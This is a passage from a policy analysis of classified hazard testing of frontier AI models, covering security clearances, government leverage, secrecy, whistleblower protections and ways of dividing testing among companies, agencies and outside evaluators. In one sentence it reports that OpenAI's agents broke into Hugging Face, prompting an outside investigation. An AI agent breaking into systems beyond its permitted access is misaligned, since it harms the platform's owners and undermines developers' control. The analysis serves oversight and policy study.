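Trump also used NSPM-11 to offer companies the security partnerships and help with vetting described earlier, along with shared intelligence about threats. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, described the combination of lucrative contracts, security partnerships and penalties as "manufacturing leverage" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz. A company that accepts this help and sells its models to the government could lose the vetting, the intelligence and the sales in a dispute.

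Becoming a contractor can bring other conditions. On November 20, Trump ordered all federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) summarizes the order. A developer that took on a classified contract only to test its models could also be accepting limits on what it tells Congress about them. The order may not cover every research agreement that could support a clearance, so the company's lawyers should check before it signs.

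### What the company would actually lose

No law requires a company to pass a classified test before it releases a model, so if the government withdraws the clearances, the company can release the model without the test. The public is less safe, but the company may not have lost much, so it has little reason to give up anything valuable to get the clearances back.

The threat of suspended clearances is much more serious if a developer has promised never to release a model until its cleared team approves it. The government could then delay a product worth billions of dollars by suspending ten people's clearances. A developer that treats the classified test as useful but optional is harder to pressure, but others have more reason to suspect that it doesn't care about the result.

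A company can avoid this choice by deciding in advance what it will do if it loses access. It could promise to run its best unclassified tests, keep the last classified result on file where the rules allow, and apply broader safeguards until classified testing resumes. A suspension would then make the model less useful to some customers but not block its release. The company should publish the policy before any dispute, because a policy written during one will look like an excuse.

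This works only if the company has kept its unclassified testing intact. Anthropic seems to have done so. It published a full assessment of two new models in September, during the litigation, and had run most of the evaluations itself. A classifier built from indicators that the government has already approved for uncleared staff can also keep running. For nuclear weapons, though, there is no good substitute for someone who knows the classified information, and a company without such a person can only make its safeguards broader.

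Individual testers have more at stake than the company does. A former weapons scientist who loses her clearance may also lose her chance of working anywhere else in her field. She might therefore be reluctant to criticize the agency that sponsors her clearance, or to tell Congress that a model the military likes is unsafe. Government testers face the same pressure, though uncleared testers do not. But it weakens the hope that company staff would act as a check on the government as well as being checked by it.

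### How much dependence in-house clearance adds

Supporters can rightly reply that external escalation depends on the government's goodwill at least as much, since the NNSA or CAISI could stop testing a company's models and the company could do nothing about it. But officials who stopped their own tests would give up their own view of a powerful model and might have to explain the decision, whereas they could suspend a few employees' clearances without losing that view and refuse to discuss individual cases.

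The government also needs the companies. Nguyen wrote that national security agencies depend on AI that they did not build and can't easily stop using. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked in the same article how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading developer. The NSA's use of Mythos during the dispute suggests that this need is real.

The agencies' need for a company's model protects the company less than it might seem to, because they can keep using the model while shutting out the company's testers. They are also trying to depend less on each company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to bring in models from several vendors at once.

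For developers that already do a lot of government business, clearances add little to the other ways the government can put pressure on them.

| Government action | What it stops | Must the company hold clearances? | What a court can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw clearances | Classified tests by company staff, and classified work for customers | Yes | Very little, unless Zaid wins his appeal |
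| Cancel contracts | Government revenue, and perhaps the basis for a facility clearance | No | Hear claims of breach or bad faith |
| Designate the company a supply-chain risk | Pentagon work, including through other contractors | No | Review the decision; two courts have disagreed |
| Require an export license | Access for foreign customers and employees | No | Untested in Anthropic's case, which ended in negotiation |
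| Stop the government's own tests | External escalation | No | Probably nothing, since the tests are voluntary |

OpenAI and Anthropic already have cleared staff and government customers. If they used some of those staff for hazard tests, the government would gain one more thing to threaten, though one much less valuable than the contracts. The change would be larger for a developer with no government business, which would need a sponsor and cleared officials, and would take on a contractor's obligations, to run a test that it could otherwise ask the government to run.

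A company whose largest customer is the Pentagon would do better to have the Energy Department sponsor the clearances for its nuclear testing, so that a dispute over military contracts doesn't automatically affect the testing team. This wouldn't protect the company from the president, who can direct both departments and did so in February.

The added dependence is therefore a stronger reason to keep the government's own tests and the company's unclassified ones running alongside a cleared team than to have no cleared team. It becomes a strong objection if the company stops using those other tests to save money. The cleared team would then be its only source of hazard assessments, and the officials who could withdraw the team's clearances would know that.

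## What outsiders can check when the evidence is classified

When a cleared team judges a model against classified information, almost nobody else is allowed to see the evidence, but others can still check the judgment in three ways. A second expert can repeat the test. An overseer with access, such as a congressional committee, an inspector general or a judge, can examine the records and question the people involved. The public can read the reasons given for the judgment and decide whether they make sense.

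Each check catches different mistakes. Suppose an expert misses one in five dangerous answers. If a second expert repeats the test and errs independently, both will miss only 4 percent of them. If half of the first expert's misses have a cause that would also fool the second, such as an error in the classified reference, the figure rises to 12 percent. An overseer who reads the first expert's notes probably won't find the missed answers, because the expert wouldn't have written down what they overlooked, but may well find that a manager changed a grade. Public readers could notice that the test included the wrong questions.

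Government testing already rules out most public scrutiny. The public never saw what the NNSA found when it tested Claude, for example. The public therefore loses little if a company runs such a test in-house. The larger loss is an outside expert's judgment, unless someone outside the company repeats the work.

| Who checks | Government runs the test | Company staff run it alone | Company staff run it and government experts repeat part |
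| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert outside the company | Yes | No | Yes, for the part they repeat |
| Congress, inspectors general and courts | Yes, through the agency's records | Only partly, through the contract and what the company sent the agency | Yes, for the agency's records |
| The public | Very little | Even less | Very little |

Tests are harder to oversee if the company runs them alone, because inspectors general and congressional committees are set up mainly to examine agencies. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, doesn't cover a private company's internal files. If a cleared tester writes a memo objecting to a model's release, the memo is an agency record if she sends it to the National Nuclear Security Administration, but usually not if it stays in the company's safe.

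Access doesn't guarantee that overseers get answers. POGO's *The Paper Trail* (2026) cites a report that leaders of GAO, Congress's audit office, told their staff in May of "significant access issues" with agencies over the previous year.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The voluntary cyber framework that the White House completed at the start of August 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about a government test. The benchmark used to determine which models the framework covers is classified, as Trump's June order required. The White House also withheld the framework itself, although TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported that it was not classified. A White House spokesperson said that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

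Five Democratic senators objected on August 3. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that they asked which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That division seems reasonable, since an appeals procedure can be published without revealing the classified evidence in an appeal.

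Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to enforce a FOIA request for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued on the group's behalf that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That claim goes further than the public evidence supports, because the June order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. But the group sued partly because it couldn't see how the voluntary arrangement worked in practice.

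In its first response, the government produced 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the result as "very partly" revealing. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The refusal followed a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

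The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of its internal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, discusses legal authority. The government withheld it as confidential advice.
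- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model. The government cited national security, the same cybersecurity law and confidential business information, because the names came from the companies' customer lists.

FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so the October refusal appears to conflict with the earlier reports that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the reports may have been wrong. A judge can read the document in private and rule on whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

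The listed messages about partners run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving early access five weeks before the date on the framework. Outsiders would not have learned this from a company's internal files.

Other governments have been more open about their powers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Office, which can, under a published law, demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. The law doesn't guarantee that the results will be published, but a developer can see what the office may ask for and challenge a demand that goes further.

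### Whether officials told the testing center to stop publishing

The best evidence that they did is a June Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the June order. The same people said the White House had also ordered the removal of the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, a removal Reuters had been unable to explain at the time.

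No written instruction is public. In the statement the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and neither confirmed nor denied the order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the reports seriously enough to write to Cairncross and another White House official, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). So the instruction probably existed, but its exact terms are unknown.

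The center still published some research. On July 17 it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model. It also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute of another Chinese model, which had come out on July 16. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, therefore overstated the case in November when it said the center had stopped publishing its research.

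Both of those assessments concern foreign models that anyone could download or would soon be able to. In late 2024 the center's predecessor and the British institute published joint reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models they had tested before release. Nothing similar on an American developer's model seems to have appeared since the June instruction. An in-house team would test American developers' models, so the public no longer sees the government's work on the models for which it would be most useful for comparison.

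### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the cyber benchmark, an adversary could use it to measure and improve its own attack tools, a risk Campus Technology also raises. A developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold without making it any safer. An attacker who read a notice that a particular model explains one step of a weapon design unusually well would know which model to use and what to ask it.

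A Semafor columnist was less troubled by the secrecy than most critics. He accepted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence, but he doubted that there was much to hide yet. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he's right, the government should tell people not to treat the review as a safety certificate.

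The reasons for secrecy differ from one kind of information to another:

| Information | What an attacker could gain | Case for secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The questions, the correct answers and the exact threshold | A way to find or build a better tool | Strong, and lasting for nuclear weapons |
| A weakness in a named model | A target | Strong until the developer fixes it |
| Names of early-access partners | A list of organizations worth breaking into | Moderate |
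| Who decides, under what law and with what appeal | Almost nothing | Weak |

The White House withheld information in all four rows of the table. There are strong reasons to keep a benchmark secret, but they don't apply to the rules for appeals. In-house testing calls for the same caution, because a company could cite the secrecy of its vault to avoid saying who had overruled the testers.

### What a cleared employee may do if she disagrees

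Suppose a cleared tester thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model and her manager disagrees. She can't publish her evidence. The standard non-disclosure agreement binds her for life unless the government releases her from it. If she doesn't know whether a fact is classified, she must check with an authorized official before she reveals it.

People with access to sensitive intelligence sign a second agreement that requires prepublication review. They must submit any writing that might contain such intelligence, or that describes related activities, before showing it to anyone who isn't authorized to see it. The agency has 30 working days to reply. At the pace of recent releases, a developer could launch a new model while the tester waited for permission to write about the last one. Courts enforce these agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA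 officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted for review, although the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets.

The agreements must state that they don't override the laws on reporting to Congress or to an inspector general. She could therefore still go to the sponsoring agency's inspector general, who can receive classified information, or to a congressional committee through a secure channel. She should get legal advice first. If that conversation will involve classified information, she should use a lawyer whose access the government has approved.

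An employee's legal protection against retaliation depends on which agency sponsors the work. Two federal statutes forbid contractors to punish employees who report, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". One covers Pentagon and NASA contractors, and the other covers contractors and grant recipients of most civilian agencies. To be protected, the employee must report to a listed recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager at the company, and the list doesn't include the press.

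Both statutes exclude work for the intelligence agencies. A tester on an NNSA contract could probably rely on the civilian statute, while one who found a dangerous cyber capability on an NSA contract would have to use a separate law for intelligence contractors. That law also forbids reprisals, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives the tester no clear right to sue. The civilian statute may also not protect testers whose company got its clearance through a cooperative research agreement, because such an agreement may count as neither a contract nor a grant. A developer in that position should promise equivalent protection in the agreement itself.

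A special law lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general. The concern must involve an intelligence activity, so a company's lenient assessment of its own chatbot may not qualify, however dangerous the chatbot is. Even where a law protects whistleblowers' jobs, they could lose their clearances, and courts will rarely examine why.

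To fill part of this gap, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell the government, Congress or their company about violations of law or serious dangers from AI, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights. It had not become law by the end of 2025, though Congress may have acted since. It would help most with dangers that break no existing law, and many hazard findings are of this kind, but it would not make it legal to give a classified transcript to a reporter.

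A narrower California law has been in force since January 2026. It covers employees at large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the law protects them when they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at the company. A cleared tester fits this description well, but could still give classified details only to someone entitled to see them, which probably rules out most of the attorney general's office.

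### Yahoo's secret email scanner

A company can also keep a secret program from its own experts. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for something that American intelligence officials had specified. The report relied on three former employees and a fourth person who knew of the events. According to Reuters, chief executive Marissa Mayer and the company's top lawyer went to the email engineers without involving the security team.

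The security team found the program within weeks, in May 2015, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Reuters' sources said Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. He reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers reach the stored emails. If so, the software had been kept secret from the people best able to spot the flaw.

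Much of this remains disputed. Stamos left for Facebook in June 2015 but didn't publicly confirm the reason. Yahoo first said only that it obeyed the law. A day later it called the report misleading and said "the mail scanning described in the article does not exist on our systems". The denial was in the present tense, so it didn't rule out a program that had already ended.

The New York Times then reported, from its own unnamed sources, that Yahoo had acted under a secret court order. It said Yahoo had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a terrorist organization, and that the collection had stopped. Reuters and the Times both had sources for some kind of scanning, but they differed on how it worked. Later that month Yahoo asked the Director of National Intelligence to say whether an order existed and, if so, to declassify it,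 because the company felt it could not properly answer the reports.

As Yahoo's case illustrates, if a cleared team asks an engineer to change a safeguard without saying why, the uncleared security staff may not know about the change, or may mistake it for an attack. A developer can reduce this risk by clearing at least one senior member of its security team and requiring the usual technical review of any code, even when the reviewers can't know its purpose. Yahoo's case was about surveillance under legal pressure, so it isn't evidence of how accurately cleared staff would test an AI model.

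### What a developer could still publish

A company can reveal a good deal about a classified test without revealing a secret. An invented notice might read:

> Six cleared employees and two government experts tested this model on nuclear questions, with and without its safeguards, over nine days in March. They completed 180 of 200 planned questions. One of the eight judged that the model had crossed the threshold we agreed on in January. We released it with an additional safeguard. The sponsoring agency holds the full record.

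The notice contains no physics, but readers learn that the test was unfinished, that somebody objected and that the company went ahead, so a senator would know whom to summon. Readers can't tell whether the objector was right or even whether the notice is true. It would be more useful if the agency or an inspector general confirmed that it was accurate.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, already give some of this. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, says who ran most of the tests and what the company concluded. The company's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 is a closer comparison for nuclear hazards. It disclosed that the NNSA did the evaluations, that Anthropic ran none internally and that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance, but it did not publish the results. Readers knew who had done the test,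 but not how many questions the experts asked, whether they finished before the release or whether they agreed with each other.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much more an unclassified report can disclose. It reports that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. CAISI also published its margins of error, and it did all this without giving readers instructions for an attack. But CAISI was describing a Chinese company's product, while an American developer would have to publish similar findings about its own.

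A notice can leak information even when every sentence is harmless on its own. If a company reports "no disagreement" for five models and omits the line for the sixth, readers will guess what happened, and attackers may look more closely at that model. The company should set the form in advance and fill in every line for every release, perhaps waiting a few weeks to report problems that engineers still have to fix. It should also describe the scope broadly, for example as "nuclear questions", because a list of the twelve design problems the experts chose would probably reveal too much.

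California law supports this approach. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to protect national security, but they must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published the invented notice when no test had taken place would therefore risk a state penalty.

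The company can't decide on the wording by itself. The NISPOM generally requires a contractor to get an agency's approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract, except for basics such as its general subject. An agency used to releasing nothing may refuse to let the company mention a disagreement. The two sides should settle this before the first test, while the agency still wants the company's cooperation and neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

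## Arrangements that divide the work between company, government and third parties

Most objections to in-house clearance are strongest when a company tests its model alone. Five arrangements would instead divide the work among the company, government and third parties. They differ in who sees the classified information, who runs the test and who decides what the result means. Under all five, American developers would still decide whether to release a model, unless they gave up that power by contract or Congress took it away.

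### A cleared company team with government re-tests

In one arrangement, the developer's cleared testers see the classified reference material and test the model as often as they like. Government experts repeat a sample of the tests, and the sponsoring agency makes the final hazard assessment. Anthropic and the NNSA divided the testing of Anthropic's nuclear classifier in a similar way on a small scale. The company ran the test prompts and the NNSA checked the labels, but the company's staff didn't need classified information to do this.

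The agency should always re-test the version the company is about to release, because the public will use it. Re-testing some earlier versions at random would also show whether the team's grades are reliable. Suppose the team tests 20 versions in a few months and is too lenient about three of them. If the agency re-tests two at random, it has a 28 percent chance of picking at least one of the three, and re-testing five raises that chance to 60 percent.

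A busy agency will be tempted to re-test less as it comes to trust the company, much as the FAA handed Boeing more and more of the checking on the 737 MAX. The agreement should therefore set a minimum amount of re-testing.

### Government experts at the company's site

Government experts could instead bring the secret information to the company, mostly in memory. They would question the model and grade its answers while company engineers operated it and switched safeguards on and off. The agency would interpret the results.

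The company might not need any cleared staff for this, but the experts couldn't discuss or write down classified information in an ordinary office. They could question the model in that office and grade its answers in a government building, but they would lose some of the speed of working on site. Otherwise the company would need an approved room and would have to meet most of the requirements that come with one.

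Uncleared engineers might also learn something from the server log. If an expert asks one follow-up question about each of nine answers and twelve about the tenth, they can tell which answer interested her. She could disguise this by asking just as many questions about some harmless answers, but she may not have time.

Finding enough experts would be difficult. LawAI described the government's AI teams as generally small and overextended, and found that even expedited hiring takes three to six months. One hiring route lets the government share the cost of borrowed staff, but it excludes for-profit companies. LawAI proposed a reserve corps of experts from many sectors, cleared in advance, whom the government could call up for short periods in a crisis. The same people could also help with planned release tests. Some would own shares in an AI company or work for a competitor of the company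 they were testing, so conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool.

### A cleared third party

Mingyan Liu began her October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists by criticizing Trump's June executive order, under which the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Liu argued that this concentrates authority without outside validation, and that nobody with the right technical expertise is in a position to catch errors. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they don't repeat the tests.

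Liu wanted the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. FFRDCs are nonprofit or university-run bodies that work mainly for a government sponsor. A center's cleared staff would see the benchmark and assess the model, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. She took this division of roles from FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, but the government would pay the FFRDCs.

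Liu named four centers suited to assessing models: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu concluded that they have no stake in whether a model is designated. This is a good argument that the centers are independent of developers, and no company team could match that independence.

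**Independence from the government** is much weaker. All four centers work under Pentagon contracts and already have relationships with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Liu counted those relationships as a qualification. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on her list, so that center would be checking its own sponsor's standard. Federal procurement rules require FFRDCs to act objectively and independently, but their sponsoring agreements must be renewed at least every five years, and a center that embarrassed its sponsor might worry about renewal.

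An FFRDC is better protection against honest mistakes than against political ones. NSA officials would presumably welcome a finding that their scoring software had counted failed attacks as successes, but they might be less receptive to a finding that the threshold seemed designed to catch one particular company's model. Choosing a center with a sponsor outside the Pentagon would help, although the president directs the other departments too.

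For nuclear tests, using a third party might change very little, because Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are themselves FFRDCs sponsored by the NNSA. If the NNSA asked one of them to assess a model, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from external escalation.

Small differences in the delay that Liu conceded could matter. In the invented 30-day window, a round with a hand-over took 12 days. Two rounds would still fit if an assessor added three days per round, but only one would fit if the assessor added four.

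### Evaluators embedded in the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They can examine its tests and run their own, but the company still decides what to release.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) added that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started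 receiving employee-like access.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

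SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access, but its work is closer to hazard assessment. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI was further behind in October, when it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had also just fired three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

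There is no public sign that any embedded evaluator holds a security clearance. METR (2026) defines its own six confidentiality levels, including a public one, but these protect developers' secrets and have no standing under the government's classification rules. A team member might have a clearance from an earlier job, but would still need an agency to approve access for this one. So far, embedded evaluators seem to provide an outside view of a company's unclassified tests without changing how classified tests are handled.

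An agency could sponsor clearances for a few third-party evaluators so that they could watch a cleared company team at work. Both the agency and the company would then control what the evaluators published about it. METR has some experience of reporting findings when it can't publish all the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it see sensitive internal data and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

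Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said the assessment had begun well before the promise to embed evaluators and was separate from it. A table like METR's could work for classified tests too, though an agency might object to any line that hinted at which answers were correct.

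Some evaluators are much more independent than others. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

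Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers to invite them back. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

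Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel isn't perfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers over the bank. Government experts at the company's site would be a closer match, though they don't have such powers over AI developers either.

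### An auditor who reports to the board

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on September 29. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board would receive the auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

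This is an audit of the company's procedures. An auditor could confirm that the testers had read all 200 flagged answers and that nobody had changed the grades, without knowing whether the grades were right. The company's existing testers would still run the hazard tests, and nobody new would see classified information. The board committee could press management to delay a release, but the quoted terms don't explicitly give it or the auditor the power to delay one.

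Those terms mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not nuclear weapons, classified information or clearances. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signers allowed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

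A company with a cleared testing team would have to fill this gap itself. The board may have formally excluded its independent directors from classified information, since that is easier than clearing people who aren't involved in classified work. The committee could then hear only a tear-line version of a finding. Clearing one committee member and one person on the auditor's staff would solve most of the problem, if the agency agreed that both needed to know.

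### When the company's team and the outsiders disagree

Suppose a company's cleared team grades a model's answers to 200 nuclear questions and finds the model safe, but an outside party concludes that four of the answers would give a weapons maker real help.

If government experts found the four answers while re-testing the team's work, the agency and the cleared testers would learn of the disagreement at about the same time. They could go through the answers together in the company's secure room, and the team might change its mind that day. The cleared senior official could also hear the details. Uncleared engineers would get only what the agency approved for them, and the public would probably hear nothing.

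The agency's assessment would officially take precedence over the company's, but it wouldn't stop the release. The company could delay voluntarily, or the agreement could require it to wait, perhaps for 14 days after any disagreement. Without such a clause, officials who wanted to stop the release would need another power, such as the export controls they used in June. The company would keep one set of grades in its safe, and the agency would keep another, which an inspector general or a congressional committee could request.

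If an FFRDC were the assessor, it would report to the agency, and the company might hear only that its model had failed. The company's cleared team could see the four answers only if the agency allowed it, so a simple misunderstanding might take weeks to clear up. The agency would then have two expert opinions to weigh, and could send the disputed answers to a third expert.

The center couldn't delay the release, and the agency couldn't delay it for a nuclear hazard either, at least under the June order. In a cyber test, the government could designate the model as a covered frontier model and ask a participating developer for the 30-day access period. The record would include the company's grades, the center's report and the agency's decision. The main benefit of including a third party is that a later investigator could see whether the agency had overruled the center.

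A new law could give the outside opinion more force. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's federal affairs lead, Anthony Cimino, on a leaked bill that the company had drafted. Cimino said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. In a nuclear case, that assessment would be classified, so the company would need lawyers with government permission to read it.

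### How the arrangements compare

Nobody has published a direct comparison of these arrangements, so the ratings below are judgments. "Good" always means good for the quality of hazard testing. For example, a good rating for dependence means the government would find it hard to use the arrangement as leverage over the company.

An asterisk marks the nine ratings that rest at least partly on published evidence. The other 21, including every rating for the FFRDC and the auditor, rest on reasoning. The evidence is strongest on what embedded evaluators may see and publish, which Anthropic and METR have described. It is weakest on the speed of external escalation, because the sixteen months that the NNSA and Anthropic took might have had little to do with handing work back and forth. The evidence on conflicts of interest in a company team comes from aviation.

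| Arrangement | Speed | Context | Conflict of interest | Dependence | Scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External escalation alone | Poor*: the one documented nuclear case took 16 months | Fair*: experts know the secrets but often little about the model | Good: testers gain nothing from a release, though their agency may use the model | Fair: the agency can stop testing, but the company needs no clearances | Fair*: agency records exist, but officials have withheld many of them |
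| Cleared company team with government re-tests | Good: most rounds need no hand-over | Good: weapons experts and engineers work together | Fair*: Boeing's staff felt pressure, but re-tests would catch frequent leniency | Poor*: officials can suspend clearances, and courts rarely intervene | Good: outside experts repeat part of the work |
| Government experts at the company | Fair*: less handing over, but too few experts | Good: experts can question the engineers directly | Good: the government pays them, though they may grow close to the company | Fair: the agency can recall them | Fair: the agency keeps the record, but nobody repeats the test |
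| FFRDC as assessor | Poor: adds a step before the agency decides | Fair: depends on what the developer shares | Good: no money from developers | Fair: the sponsor controls the assessor's work | Good: others can compare its report with the agency's decision |
| Embedded evaluators, uncleared | Good: they are there as the work happens, but only for unclassified tests | Fair*: close to an employee's access, with no known access to secrets | Fair*: METR takes no AI-company money, but Accenture does | Good: no clearances to withdraw | Fair*: METR can publish, but Anthropic redacted much of its key evidence |
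| Auditor reporting to the board | Fair: leaves the testing cycle as it is | Poor: checks procedures, not answers | Fair: independent directors get the reports, but the company picks the auditor | Good: needs no clearance for unclassified work | Poor: the quoted terms don't require publication |
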